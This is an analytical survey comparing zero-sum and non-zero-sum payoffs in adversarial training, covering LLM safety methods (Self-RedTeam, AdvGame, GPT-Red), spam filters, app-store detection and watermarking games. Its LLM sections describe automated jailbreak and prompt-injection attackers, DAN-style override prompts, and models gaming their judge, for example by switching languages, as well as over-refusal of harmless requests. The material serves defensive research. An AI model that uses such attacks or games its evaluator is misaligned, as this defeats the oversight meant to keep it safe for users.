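### A safety guarantee at equilibrium

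The main theoretical argument for zero-sum payoffs is a theorem by Liu and colleagues. They assume that the defender's payoff is −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, that the attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's, and that refusing is always safe. They conclude that at a Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every possible request.

Suppose the defender's equilibrium strategy included an unsafe reply to some request. An attacker that always sent this request would give the defender a payoff of −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well for the attacker, so the defender would also get −1 in equilibrium. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing every request, so its strategy wouldn't be a best response and the pair of strategies couldn't be an equilibrium.

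The guarantee has several conditions:

- "Safe" means safe according to the judge.
- Refusing must pay at least 0, and an unsafe reply must pay less. With the amounts in the table, a harmful reply to a harmless request pays the same as a refusal, so r_h has to be larger than r_r.
- The attacker must be free to send the dangerous request. Liu and colleagues interpret the extra payoffs for format and faithfulness as soft limits on what the players may do. The guarantee then covers only attackers that stay within those limits.
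- Training must reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard in practice, and the theorem doesn't say that it will happen.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given request, whereas language models normally draw their replies at random. Suppose the attacker can send a request that the defender can only refuse, for a payoff of 0. On another request, the defender gives an excellent reply (worth 1) with probability 0.7 and an unsafe one (worth −1) with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.4. The attacker prefers the first request and never sends the second, so the defender's unsafe replies don't lower its payoff and the two strategies can be an equilibrium. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a defender that randomises has an average payoff of at least 0 on every request.

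The argument seems to work even if the payoffs don't cancel exactly, as long as harmful replies are the attacker's best outcomes and the defender would rather refuse than give one. If any request led to a harmful reply, the attacker would send that request or one that worked at least as well, and the defender would do better by refusing.

The defender's best reply to a given request doesn't depend on the attacker's payoff. *MAGIC* (2026) makes the order of moves explicit by treating safety training as a sequential game between two separate models. It freezes the attacker while the defender learns the best response to each request, then updates the attacker, taking the defender's reaction into account. The attacker's payoff still matters because it determines which requests the defender trains on.

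*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) gives a more practical reason for zero-sum payoffs. One model again plays both roles, and a single safety score between 1 and 5 determines both payoffs. The paper argues that linking the payoffs in this way stabilises training and prevents degenerate solutions in which both sides' results improve at once.

### The case against zero-sum payoffs

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that zero-sum payoffs make the attacker's task too easy. A good defender answers harmless requests and *deflects* harmful ones by offering safe, related information instead. A zero-sum attacker can therefore win by getting the defender to write gibberish, which does neither. The defender then trains on requests that confuse it instead of requests that hide a harmful purpose.

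Their method, AdvGame, reverses the criterion instead of the sign. For a harmful seed, the judge prefers deflection when it assesses the defender and compliance when it assesses the attacker. For a harmless seed, it does the opposite. Some invented scores out of ten for replies to a harmful request show the difference:

| Reply | Defender's score (deflection) | Attacker's score if zero-sum | Attacker's score in AdvGame (compliance) |
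| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer | 0 | 0 | 9 |

In AdvGame, gibberish earns the attacker no more than a refusal, whereas a zero-sum attacker would value it as highly as a full answer. The two players' scores in the table add up to 9, 4, 0 and 9, so a defender that subtracted its own score from 9 would infer the attacker's score correctly for the deflection and the full answer but be badly wrong for the gibberish.

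The objection applies less directly to Self-RedTeam. WildGuard would presumably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. If the request was harmful, the attacker would then get 0, which is between its payoffs for a refusal (−2) and a harmful reply (2). If the request was harmless, the gibberish would count as a proper answer and the attacker would get its worst payoff. Gibberish is useless to an honest user, so these labels are flawed, but Paulus and colleagues describe a different flaw.

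AdvGame uses two models with separate weights, because Paulus and colleagues consider a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to be unsafe as a defender. One round of their main version goes as follows:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless seed and writes two versions of it.
2. The judge rejects any version that changes the seed's meaning.
3. The defender, which doesn't see the seed, writes two replies to each remaining version.
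4. The judge picks the better of the two replies to each version.
5. If both versions remain, the judge compares their winning replies by the attacker's criterion and picks the more effective version.
6. The program makes the winning texts more likely and the losing ones less likely.

In step 5, the attacker is judged on the defender's better reply, so it trains against a slightly improved defender. Only this step uses the defender's results directly in the attacker's training.

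Steps 4 and 5 produce rankings rather than numerical payoffs, so one player's payoff can't be calculated by subtracting the other's from a constant. Paulus and colleagues infer payoffs by assuming that the difference between two texts' payoffs determines how often one ranks above the other. This does not determine the payoffs' absolute level.

In the equilibrium that Paulus and colleagues analyse, the defender's reply can depend on the original seed and on whether it was harmful. In training, the defender has to infer both from the rewritten request, so even a complete record of past rounds isn't enough to determine what kind of attacker it is facing.

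### Comparing the two approaches

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, but no experiment in their paper changes only whether the payoffs are zero-sum. The closest is a version of AdvGame in which the judge gives each reply a numerical score, as in Self-RedTeam. This version still differs from Self-RedTeam in using separate weights for the attacker and defender, a different judge, and attacker payoffs that aren't the negative of the defender's.

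The table shows how often disguised harmful requests succeeded on WildJailbreak and on HarmBench, another standard collection. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests written to look suspicious.

| | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, original | 69.6% | 31.6% | 100.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 16.8% | 98.4% |
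| AdvGame with scores | 22.3% | 14.9% | 93.6% |
| AdvGame with rankings | 8.5% | 4.7% | 94.4% |
| **Llama 3.1-8B**, original | 58.6% | 25.0% | 98.8% |
| Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 14.9% | 72.8% |
| AdvGame with scores | 1.5% | 1.7% | 45.6% |
| AdvGame with rankings | 6.4% | 7.4% | 69.9% |

With numerical scores, AdvGame stopped more attacks than Self-RedTeam on both models, but it also refused more harmless requests, including more than half of them on Llama. This looks more like a different balance between caution and helpfulness than a clear advantage for non-zero-sum payoffs. The evidence for the version with rankings is stronger. On Qwen, that version stopped many more attacks than the version with scores and answered slightly more harmless requests.

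Other parts of AdvGame also had large effects. On Qwen, replacing rankings with scores in the main version, with the rest of its learning method unchanged, raised the WildJailbreak attack rate from 8.5% to 30.8%. Generating text with the latest weights instead of the usual moving average of recent weights raised the rate to 49.5%. When the attacker stopped learning how to break the defender, the rate rose only to 16.6%. Any of the other differences between AdvGame and Self-RedTeam could therefore account for much of the gap between them.

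The Llama comparison is also less reliable than the Qwen one. Paulus and colleagues used the published Self-RedTeam model for Qwen but had to train their own for Llama. Their version answered 72.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, while Liu and colleagues reported 93.6%. Small changes to the training can have effects of this size. When Liu and colleagues removed the practice on ordinary questions, the figure fell to 85.2%, and when they also removed the private reasoning, it fell to 52.8%.

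Paulus and colleagues think their Llama defender refuses so many harmless requests because its attacker is weak. An attacker that can't make harmless requests look suspicious gives the defender little practice in answering such requests. If they are right, rewarding the attacker for provoking needless refusals helps only when the attacker is skilled enough to provoke them.

### Payoffs that mirror each other only in part

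Two methods from 2026 combine opposed payoffs with payoffs that only one side receives. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe AdvGRPO, which trains an attacker and a defender in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns. For a harmful request, a judge gives the attack a score A between 0 and 1. The attacker receives A and the defender receives 1 − A, so this part of the game is constant-sum.

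The attacker also receives a score for whether its prompt is coherent, keeps to the assigned strategy and pursues the original aim. This score lets the attacker learn while most of its attacks still fail, and it discourages the useless prompts that the attacker might write if it were rewarded only for the defender's failures. Harmless requests go directly to the defender, which receives a helpfulness score that does not affect the attacker's reward.

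A defender that receives 0.7 on a harmful request could subtract this from 1 to find the attack score, 0.3. That would not give it the attacker's full payoff, because the number used to train the attacker also depends on the quality score and on how both scores compare with those of other attempts at the same request.

The attacker gets more information here than in Self-RedTeam. In multi-turn conversations, it sees each reply before writing its next message and receives a separate score for every turn, so it can learn during the conversation as well as between updates to its weights.

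Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a much larger system that OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6. The attacker mostly practises *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in something a model reads, such as a web page, divert it from the user's task. A round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, one of several defenders, a place for the attack and a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
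2. The attacker drafts an attack and tries it on the defender, revising it as often as its budget allows.
3. The program checks whether the final attack is valid. An invalid one earns 0.
4. The program inserts a valid attack into the defender's task, and the defender carries on from there.
5. Both models learn from the result of this final attempt.

The attacker earns its payoff by achieving its goal, and the defender earns its payoff by resisting the attack and completing the user's task. If the defender ignores the hidden instructions but fails the task, neither side succeeds. Wallace and colleagues call the payoffs "typically asymmetric". Calculating the attacker's payoff by subtracting the defender's from a constant would count this failure as a successful attack.

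Monitoring is also one-sided. After a trial, the attacker may see everything the defender did and the probabilities the defender gave to the words it wrote. The defender sees only its input, with the attack already inserted. It doesn't see the trials, though the developer has a record of them.

### The judge as the source of payoffs

In all these methods, the payoffs come mainly from a judge's verdicts. When the attacker's score from the judge is the negative of the defender's, the developer knows exactly what the attacker scored, but not how much harm the reply would do.

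Suppose 40 of the defender's 1,000 replies would cause real harm, and the judge identifies 30 of those. The payoffs can still add up to zero on every reply. Training can remove the 30, but the other 10 remain because they count as failed attacks, and the attacker is not rewarded for finding more like them. If the judge also labels some harmless replies as harmful, the attacker is rewarded for provoking those, and the defender learns to avoid giving them.

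A model can also learn to score well with the judge without becoming safer. When Paulus and colleagues replaced rankings with scores, both players' payoffs rose in validation tests, but the final defender was less safe and less useful. Payoffs were also higher with a 7-billion-parameter judge than with a 32-billion-parameter one. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the players had found weaknesses in the judge, though payoffs from different judges aren't directly comparable.

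Bullwinkel and colleagues added fixed rules for two such problems. Attackers often answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the defender, so one rule sets the prompt-quality score to 0 when there are signs of this. The other sets the defender's payoff to 0 if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, which stops it from evading the judge by switching languages. With this second rule, the game is no longer constant-sum. If such a reply gets an attack score of 0.1, the payoffs add up to 0.1 instead of 1.

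Liu and colleagues checked whether their defender had only learned to score well with WildGuard, the judge used in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and then tested it with WildGuard. This version did better than the WildGuard-trained one on 8 of 11 measures of safety and helpfulness. Their defenders also improved in tests scored by other judges. This is good evidence that the gains don't depend on one judge's quirks, although the judges could share mistakes.

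They also point to benchmarks with their own fixed labels, including DAN, a collection of prompts that tell a model to ignore its restrictions. This evidence is weaker because a label on a request doesn't show whether the reply is harmful. Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of DAN prompts on Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0% to 22.2%. Paulus and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the judge, measured 36.3% both before and after training. The two teams got similar results on HarmBench, so they don't disagree on every benchmark. Different judges or different versions of the trained model could explain the gap on DAN.

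### Attackers outside the training game

Trained defenders are nowhere near securing the minimax value, so how well they handle new attackers is a matter for experiment.

Training a language model against an automated attacker can also protect it from some attacks it didn't train against. On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request in readable language, from 45.0% to 7.2%. The defender hadn't trained against PAIR, but the attacker it trained against also wrote readable requests. The reduction was smaller for GCG, which uses access to the target's weights to search for strings of text that are often unreadable. GCG's success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, slightly worse than the 23.4% for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame penalises its attacker for producing text that is far from ordinary language, so its defender sees few such strings in training.

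AdvGame's results on Llama also varied between collections of attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 58.6% to 6.4% on WildJailbreak, which had supplied the training seeds, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on DAN. Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with three other defences, applied to a similar Llama model, that all held the success rate on DAN to 1% or less. The model with one of these defences answered only 11.2% of harmless requests made to look suspicious, compared with 69.9% for the model trained with AdvGame.

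Self-RedTeam's defender trains on single requests and did less well against attacks spread over a conversation. Liu and colleagues tested 50 harmful aims with X-Teaming, which pursues each aim over several turns. Against Qwen2.5-14B, it achieved 38 of them before training and 33 after. PAIR's success rate on the same model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%.

The defender's training also depends on how varied the attacks are. Liu and colleagues found that when an attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When both sides learned, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8%. But attacks can still become less varied when both sides learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw diversity collapse in AdvGRPO, and two recent techniques for preventing it didn't solve the problem.

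GPT-Red trains against several defenders at once so that it learns to probe for each one's weaknesses instead of memorising those of a single opponent. Wallace and colleagues report that it found more successful attacks than human testers in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. It also reliably broke OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train every new production model since GPT-5.2, so some of the models GPT-Red broke had already trained against an automated attacker.

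## When the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss

A detector that looks for attackers will sometimes flag an ordinary user by mistake. This false alarm lowers the defender's payoff without raising the attacker's, so their payoffs don't add up to a constant even if their interests are otherwise completely opposed.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, model a detector of this kind. One of their examples is an app store that has to find malicious apps. The attacker is a developer who decides what a malicious app does. The defender is the store, which decides which apps to flag. They choose simultaneously and know each other's payoff functions. The developer's payoff from attack v against rule c is

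u_A(v, c) = R(v) − c_d × flag(v, c),

where flag(v, c) is 1 if the rule flags the attack and 0 if it doesn't. R(v) is the reward from the attack. The developer keeps it even if the store detects the app, because the app has already made money by then. The cost of detection, c_d, is the future income that the developer loses. The store's payoff is

u_D(v, c) = −u_A(v, c) − F(c), with F(c) = ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × (share of honest apps that c flags).

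Here p is the fraction of apps that are malicious, and c_fa is the cost of one false alarm. There are (1 − p)/p honest apps for every malicious one, so F(c) is the cost of false alarms per malicious app.

The payoffs add up to −F(c), where F(c) is a private cost that depends only on the store's choice. Adding F(c) to the developer's payoff therefore makes the game zero-sum without changing either side's best responses. Dritsoula and colleagues use this to find every equilibrium. They are surprised that most research on security games keeps to zero-sum payoffs when the conversion is so simple.

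### One round in the app store

Suppose a malicious app can collect a little, some or a lot of personal data, for a reward of 1, 2 or 3. Among honest apps, 60% collect a little, 30% some and 10% a lot. One app in five is malicious, detection costs the developer 4, and a false alarm costs the store 2. Flagging every honest app would then cost the store 8 per malicious app. Each cell shows the developer's payoff and then the store's:

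| | Flag every app | Flag "some" and "a lot" | Flag "a lot" | Flag nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect a little | −3, −5 | 1, −4.2 | 1, −1.8 | 1, −1 |
| Collect some | −2, −6 | −2, −1.2 | 2, −2.8 | 2, −2 |
| Collect a lot | −1, −7 | −1, −2.2 | −1, 0.2 | 3, −3 |

In one round, the developer collects some data and the store flags every app that collects some or a lot. The developer gets 2 − 4 = −2. The store gains 2 from this but loses 3.2 to false alarms, so its total is −1.2. If the store assumed that the developer's payoff was minus its own, it would conclude that the developer had gained 1.2, when the developer actually lost 2.

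The store can correct the mistake by adding back the 3.2 if it knows how many honest apps its rule flags, which it could find out by investigating the flagged apps. But it also needs to know about the malicious apps it let through, and it can't tell those from honest ones.

### Random thresholds

No fixed rule is stable in this example. If the store flags only apps that collect a lot, the developer collects some. If the store then lowers its threshold, the developer collects a little, and the store's best response is to flag nothing. The developer can then safely collect a lot.

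Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the store loses nothing by considering only *threshold* rules, which flag every app whose reward to an attacker reaches a certain level. With 100 possible attacks there are 2¹⁰⁰ rules but only 101 thresholds. In equilibrium the store normally draws its threshold at random. Except at the ends of the range it uses, a threshold at reward r_i has probability

(r_i − r_{i−1})/c_d.

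This makes the risk of detection rise just fast enough to cancel the extra reward. In the example, the store flags both "some" and "a lot" with probability 0.25, only "a lot" with probability 0.25, and nothing with probability 0.5. It therefore detects the three attacks with probabilities 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and each attack earns the developer 1 on average.

The developer's choice has to leave the store indifferent too. Flagging a certain kind of app brings the store c_d times the probability that the developer submits one, and costs it some false alarms. The two balance if the developer uses attack v with probability

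((1 − p)/p) × (c_fa/c_d) × P(v),

where P(v) is the share of honest apps that look like v. In the example this is twice the honest share, so the developer collects some data with probability 0.6 and a lot with probability 0.2. The remaining 0.2 goes to collecting a little. Among the more rewarding attacks, then, the attacker imitates honest users.

The developer earns 1 in this equilibrium and the store loses 2. The difference is the average cost of false alarms.

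The store's mix gives it −2 against all three attacks, so it is also the store's worst-case strategy. Dritsoula and colleagues recommend it even to a defender who doubts that the attacker is rational. They also point out that the equilibrium strategies stay the same if the store loses more or less from an attack than the developer gains. The guarantee no longer holds after that change, though. Suppose the store loses 5 instead of 1 from an app that collects a little. The store's equilibrium mix never flags such apps, so a developer who always submits them leaves the store with −6, whereas flagging nothing would have guaranteed it −5.

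The thresholds depend on what each attack is worth to the attacker, not on how unusual the app looks.

Dritsoula and colleagues also use a numerical example to study what happens when the attacker doesn't know how the detector works. The detector first counts only how often a user accesses a valuable server, then starts to consider the user's failed connections too. While the attacker is unaware of this change, it keeps its old strategy and the defender's payoff rises. The payoff drops once the attacker finds out. After both sides have adapted to the second feature, the defender is still better off than with one feature, but has lost much of the benefit.

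### How far the conversion reaches

In the model, detection raises the store's payoff by as much as it lowers the developer's. The game can be converted to a zero-sum game without this assumption, though Dritsoula and colleagues call it technically important. Suppose detection lowers the developer's payoff by 4 and raises the store's by only 2. With a weight of γ = 0.5 on the developer's payoff, the two detection terms cancel and the game passes Heyman and Gupta's test.

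Spam is a harder case, and Dritsoula and colleagues exclude it from their model. A blocked message earns the spammer nothing, so the amount at stake in detection varies from message to message. Suppose a scam earns the spammer 10 and costs the recipient 10, while an advertisement earns 1 and costs 5 in wasted time. The test would require γ = 1 for the scam and γ = 5 for the advertisement, so no single γ fits both and no conversion exists.

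### Spam filters as prediction games

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, studied spam filtering as a *prediction game*, in which one player chooses a predictive model and the other can change the data the model will be used on. The players' costs needn't be opposed. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) extended this idea in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, treating all senders, honest and abusive, as a single player.

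The filter gives each message x a score z = w · x, where w is a list of weights for the words in it, and blocks the message if z is positive. Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and let x′ be the message after the sender has rewritten it. In the version based on logistic regression, a standard method for sorting things into two classes, the players try to minimise these costs:

- Filter: the average of log(1 + e^(−yz)), plus ρ_F × ½‖w‖².
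- Senders: the average of log(1 + e^z), plus ρ_S × the average of ½‖x′ − x‖².

The second term in each line is a private cost. The filter pays for large weights, which tend to fit the training mail too closely, and the senders pay for rewriting their messages. The first terms are what make the game more than a zero-sum game with costs:

| Score of the message | Filter's loss if it is spam | Filter's loss if it is legitimate | Sender's loss |
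| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

For spam, the two sides rank the scores in opposite order, but their combined losses are 2.25, 1.39 and 2.25. For legitimate mail, their losses are the same, because neither side wants the filter to block it.

The Nash version, in which the players move simultaneously, is useful as advice only if there is a single equilibrium, because two players who aim for different equilibria can both do arbitrarily badly. The 2009 paper gave a condition for uniqueness, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. The corrected theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium for the logistic version if all messages count equally and ρ_F × ρ_S is at least 1. In tests, Brückner and colleagues still reached the same equilibrium from every starting point when the product was a quarter of the required value. When it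 was an eighth or a sixteenth of that value, some runs failed to converge or ended at different points.

In the Stackelberg version of the game in Brückner and Scheffer (2011), *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, the senders see the filter before they rewrite anything. This suits spammers who can test messages against the filter. The mathematics is simplest if the senders' loss is the score z. Each sender then changes x to x − w/ρ_S, which lowers the score by ‖w‖²/ρ_S. If ‖w‖² = 2 and ρ_S = 4, every score falls by 0.5. A filter that should score spam at least 1 and legitimate mail at most −1 after the rewriting should therefore aim for at least 1.5 and at most −0.5 in training. This is equivalent to an existing method, the support vector machine with uneven margins, which here requires a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

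### What the email experiments found

Both papers tested filters on four collections of real email, the largest with 169,612 messages from an email provider. Each filter trained on 400 old messages and then classified later ones, divided into 20 periods. This gives 80 comparisons between any two filters. The measure of success combined the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that really was spam. The table shows how often each filter in the 2011 paper was significantly better and how often it was significantly worse:

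| | Against the zero-sum filter | Against ordinary logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash filter | 57 better, 2 worse | 72 better, 0 worse |
| Stackelberg filter, logistic loss | 48 better, 9 worse | 57 better, 5 worse |
| Stackelberg filter, linear loss | 46 better, 17 worse | 48 better, 6 worse |
| Zero-sum filter | | 29 better, 0 worse |

The zero-sum filter did better than logistic regression but worse than the filters with more realistic payoffs. The order of moves seems to have mattered little, since the Nash filter was better than the logistic Stackelberg filter 14 times and worse 16 times.

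The zero-sum filter sets the senders' loss to minus its own loss for every message, including legitimate ones, so it guards against people who try to get their own mail blocked. This may be one reason for its results. In the Nash equilibrium, by contrast, senders hardly change legitimate mail. On the email provider's messages, Brückner and colleagues' logistic version predicts 22.5 added and 31.2 deleted words per spam message, and about one of each per legitimate message.

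The evidence on worst-case filters is less consistent. Both papers tested an existing one, a support vector machine trained to withstand the most harmful changes to a message. In the 2011 paper, it did better than an ordinary support vector machine 64 times and worse twice. In the 2012 paper, which used a different variant and tuning, it did better 20 times and worse 30 times.

A more basic problem is that the spammers in these collections had never encountered any of the filters. The tests therefore measure how well a filter handles changes in spam over the years, not how well it handles a spammer who responds to it. To test the latter, Brückner and colleagues simulated senders who rewrite their messages as the equilibrium prescribes. On the email provider's messages, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 against unchanged mail and 0.912 against rewritten mail, while the Nash filter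 scored 0.924 and 0.925. The Nash filter was more robust, but it scored 3.3 points lower than logistic regression on unchanged mail and 1.3 points higher on rewritten mail, where the simulated senders behaved exactly as the filter's design assumed.

The advantage of the game-theoretic filters also shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 3,200 messages, and a real email provider has far more than that.

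### A thief and a watermarked model

Developers can watermark a classifier by training it on *trigger* pictures with secret labels. If somebody steals the model, the owner can query it with the trigger pictures and use the secret labels as proof of ownership. A thief can try to remove the watermark by altering the model, but neither side wants to make the model worthless.

Huang and Wu (2025), in *A Game Between the Defender and the Attacker for Trigger-based Black-box Model Watermarking*, describe this as partial cooperation. The owner chooses α, the proportion of trigger pictures in training, and the thief chooses β, the intensity of the attack. Let r be the model's robustness for that pair of choices, which is high if the attack does little damage to the watermark or the model. The payoffs are

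u_D = −I_D − αO_D − (Q + 1 − S)L_D + S G_D,

u_A = −I_A − βO_A − (Q + r)L_A + (1 − r)G_A.

For each player, I is a fixed investment, O is the running cost of a stronger watermark or attack, L is the penalty for failure and G is the gain from success. Both players suffer the quality loss Q = k(α + β). The thief's success rate is 1 − r. The owner's is S = (1 − β)(1 − λα) + βr, where λ determines how much the trigger pictures lower the model's accuracy.

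The owner and the thief therefore weight robustness r differently. If r falls by 0.1, the thief's success rate rises by 0.1, while the owner's falls by 0.02 under a light attack (β = 0.2) and by 0.08 under a heavy one (β = 0.8).

To find an equilibrium, Huang and Wu reduce the game to two watermarks and two attacks, and assume that O = kG for each player. After some algebra, the owner wants to make S − kα as large as possible, and the thief wants to make kβ + r as small as possible. The following figures are invented, with k = λ = 0.5, α = 0.1 or 0.4, and β = 0.2 or 0.8:

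| Watermark | Attack | Robustness r | Owner's S − kα | Thief's kβ + r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Light | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| Weak | Heavy | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.7 |
| Strong | Light | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Strong | Heavy | 0.7 | 0.52 | 1.1 |

A heavy attack pays against the weak watermark but not against the strong one, and the strong watermark pays only against the heavy attack. So both players have to mix. The owner uses the weak watermark with probability

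(k(β₂ − β₁) − s)/(w − s),

where w and s are the amounts by which the heavier attack lowers the robustness of the weakly and the strongly marked model. Here it is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 1/3. The thief uses the light attack with probability 0.14/0.39, or about 0.36. (The final formula in the paper would give 0.48, because its denominator doesn't match the derivation that leads up to it.)

The cooperative part of the game has surprisingly little effect on this result. The quality a player destroys acts as a penalty on its own action, and it can't control the quality the other player destroys. With γ = 1.3, the game in the table passes Heyman and Gupta's test, so a zero-sum game has the same equilibrium. The same is true of any game in which each player has two actions and, as here, at least one player wants to switch whichever pair of actions they choose. It may not be true with more than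 two watermarks or attacks. Huang and Wu didn't test any of this on real models.

### Attackers that maximise the wrong payoff

Assuming a zero-sum game can also weaken an attack. An *adversarial policy* is a strategy that an attacker learns in order to make one particular opponent play badly, for instance in a simulated sport. Guo, Wu and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-Player Competitive Games* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2021) that the earlier method relies heavily on the zero-sum assumption. That method trains the attacker to maximise its own payoff, which is the same as minimising the victim's only if the payoffs are opposed.

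Suppose a win is worth 1, and a loss or a draw is worth −1. If an attacker can't win and considers only its own payoff, it has no reason to prefer a draw to a loss, even though a draw would lower the victim's payoff from 1 to −1. Guo and colleagues changed the attacker's goal and report that the new attack exploited victims significantly better than the earlier one. Agents they retrained against the new attacker also became harder to exploit.

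### The charge of pessimism

Brückner and colleagues call it overly pessimistic to assume that an attacker wants to do as much damage as possible when its aim is something else, such as profit. Dritsoula and colleagues criticize most earlier work on robust classifiers for the same reason. A defender that prepares for the most harmful attack gives up performance against the attacks it will face.

The charge against pessimism has no force in the app-store game. The zero-sum version of that game changes only the developer's payoffs and keeps the store's. A pessimistic store that knows nothing about the developer's aims, but counts its own losses and false alarms correctly, therefore chooses the same random thresholds as a fully informed store. Pessimism hurts the defender only where the game cannot be converted this way, or where the attacker is predictable enough to exploit. Spam filtering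 cannot be converted this way, and the experiments on it support the charge, within the limits of the data.

The alternative is to model the attacker's real payoffs, which requires knowing them. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ_S, the senders' cost of rewriting, from the most recent training mail. Changing ρ_S barely affected the filter's results on that mail but considerably affected its results on later mail, so they concluded that ρ_S is hard to estimate without further knowledge of the senders. A wrong model can also lead to large losses. Brückner and Scheffer warn that if the filter plays its part of a Nash equilibrium and the senders don't play theirs, both sides may do arbitrarily badly.

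### A probability distribution over payoffs

*Adversarial risk analysis*, developed by Ríos Insua and colleagues, is a Bayesian middle way. The defender is uncertain about the attacker's payoffs, so it assigns probabilities to the payoffs the attacker might have. It works out what the attacker would do in each case and uses the results to calculate the probability of each attack. It then chooses the defence with the highest expected payoff.

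In the app-store game, suppose developers can find out the store's rule. The store considers flagging only apps that collect a lot of data. It believes half of malicious developers are careful and value their future income at 4, as before, while the other half are impatient and value it at 0.5. A careful developer would collect some data, for a payoff of 2, and leave the store with −2.8. An impatient one would collect a lot and accept detection, for a payoff of 2.5, and leave the store with 0.2. The store's expected payoff is −1.3, which is better than the −2 that its random thresholds guarantee.

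The usual reply is that the probabilities may be wrong. If all the developers are careful, the fixed rule gives the store −2.8, which is worse than the −2 guaranteed by the random thresholds. At least 27% of developers must be impatient for the fixed rule to do better. The store may not be able to tell from its own records how common they are, because a store that has always flagged heavy data collection mostly catches impatient developers and could easily overestimate their share. The random thresholds guarantee −2 without such an estimate, as long as the store knows its own losses and keeps each draw of the threshold secret.

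If developers can't observe the rule, the store also needs a probability distribution over what they expect the store to do. Their expectations depend on what they think the store believes about them, and so on, much as in level-k reasoning. Each step adds another distribution that the store can hardly check.

A defender can also act only partly on its beliefs. Suppose the store uses the fixed rule half the time and the random thresholds the other half, and developers know this but not which applies on a given day. A careful developer still collects some data and an impatient one collects a lot, so the store's payoff is −2.4 or −0.9. The store averages −1.65 if its beliefs are right and gets no less than −2.4 if they are wrong.

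## Attackers who act to mislead a learning defender

A defender that is unsure what an attacker wants can try to infer it from the attacks. For example, an app store could infer what malicious developers value from the apps they submit. But a developer who knows that the store is learning may submit an app partly to mislead it. Perfect monitoring doesn't prevent this, because the store sees what the developer did but not why.

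### When only the attacker knows the payoffs

*On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) traces the theory of such games to reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the early 1960s. In their basic model, chance picks one of several zero-sum games, which two players then play repeatedly. One player knows which game was picked, while the other knows only the probabilities. After each round both players see both actions, but the uninformed player doesn't see its payoff.

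Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, describes a classic example with two equally likely two-by-two games. The informed player gets 1 at top left and 0 elsewhere in one game, and 1 at bottom right and 0 elsewhere in the other.

To turn this into a contest between an attacker and a defender, suppose that valuable data are on one of two servers and only the attacker knows which. In each round the attacker attacks one server and the defender guards one. The attacker's payoffs are:

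| | Defender guards server 2 | Defender guards server 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker attacks server 1 | 1 if the data are there, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Attacker attacks server 2 | 0 | 1 if the data are there, otherwise 0 |

The defender sees which server the attacker chose, but copying the data leaves no trace, so the defender can't tell whether it lost anything. It knows the game is zero-sum, but it can't work out the attacker's payoff because it doesn't observe its own.

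Suppose the attacker uses its information openly and always attacks the server with the data. If the defender guards a server at random in the first round, the attack succeeds with probability 1/2. From the second round on, the defender knows where the data are and guards that server, so the attacker's long-run average payoff is 0.

The attacker could instead ignore what it knows and choose a server by coin toss in every round. Half of its attacks hit the right server. The defender learns nothing from them, so on average it leaves the right server unguarded half the time, and the attacker earns 1/4 per round. Using the information openly is better in a one-round game and equally good over two rounds, but tossing a coin is better in any longer game. Renault shows that the attacker can't guarantee more than 1/4 per round in the long run. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) describe a general trade-off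 between a short-term gain and a long-term informed advantage.

Aumann and Maschler extended their theorem to other kinds of monitoring. Applied to the two servers, it gives these long-run averages:

| What the defender sees after each round | Attacker's average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| Both actions | 1/4 |
| Both actions and its own payoff | 0 |

If the defender sees nothing, the attacker can attack the data directly in every round and succeed half the time. If the defender sees both the attacker's moves and its own payoff, it learns where the data are from the first successful attack, so the attacker can keep the location secret only by never succeeding. In this game, seeing the attacker's moves halves the defender's loss, and seeing its own payoff as well removes the rest.

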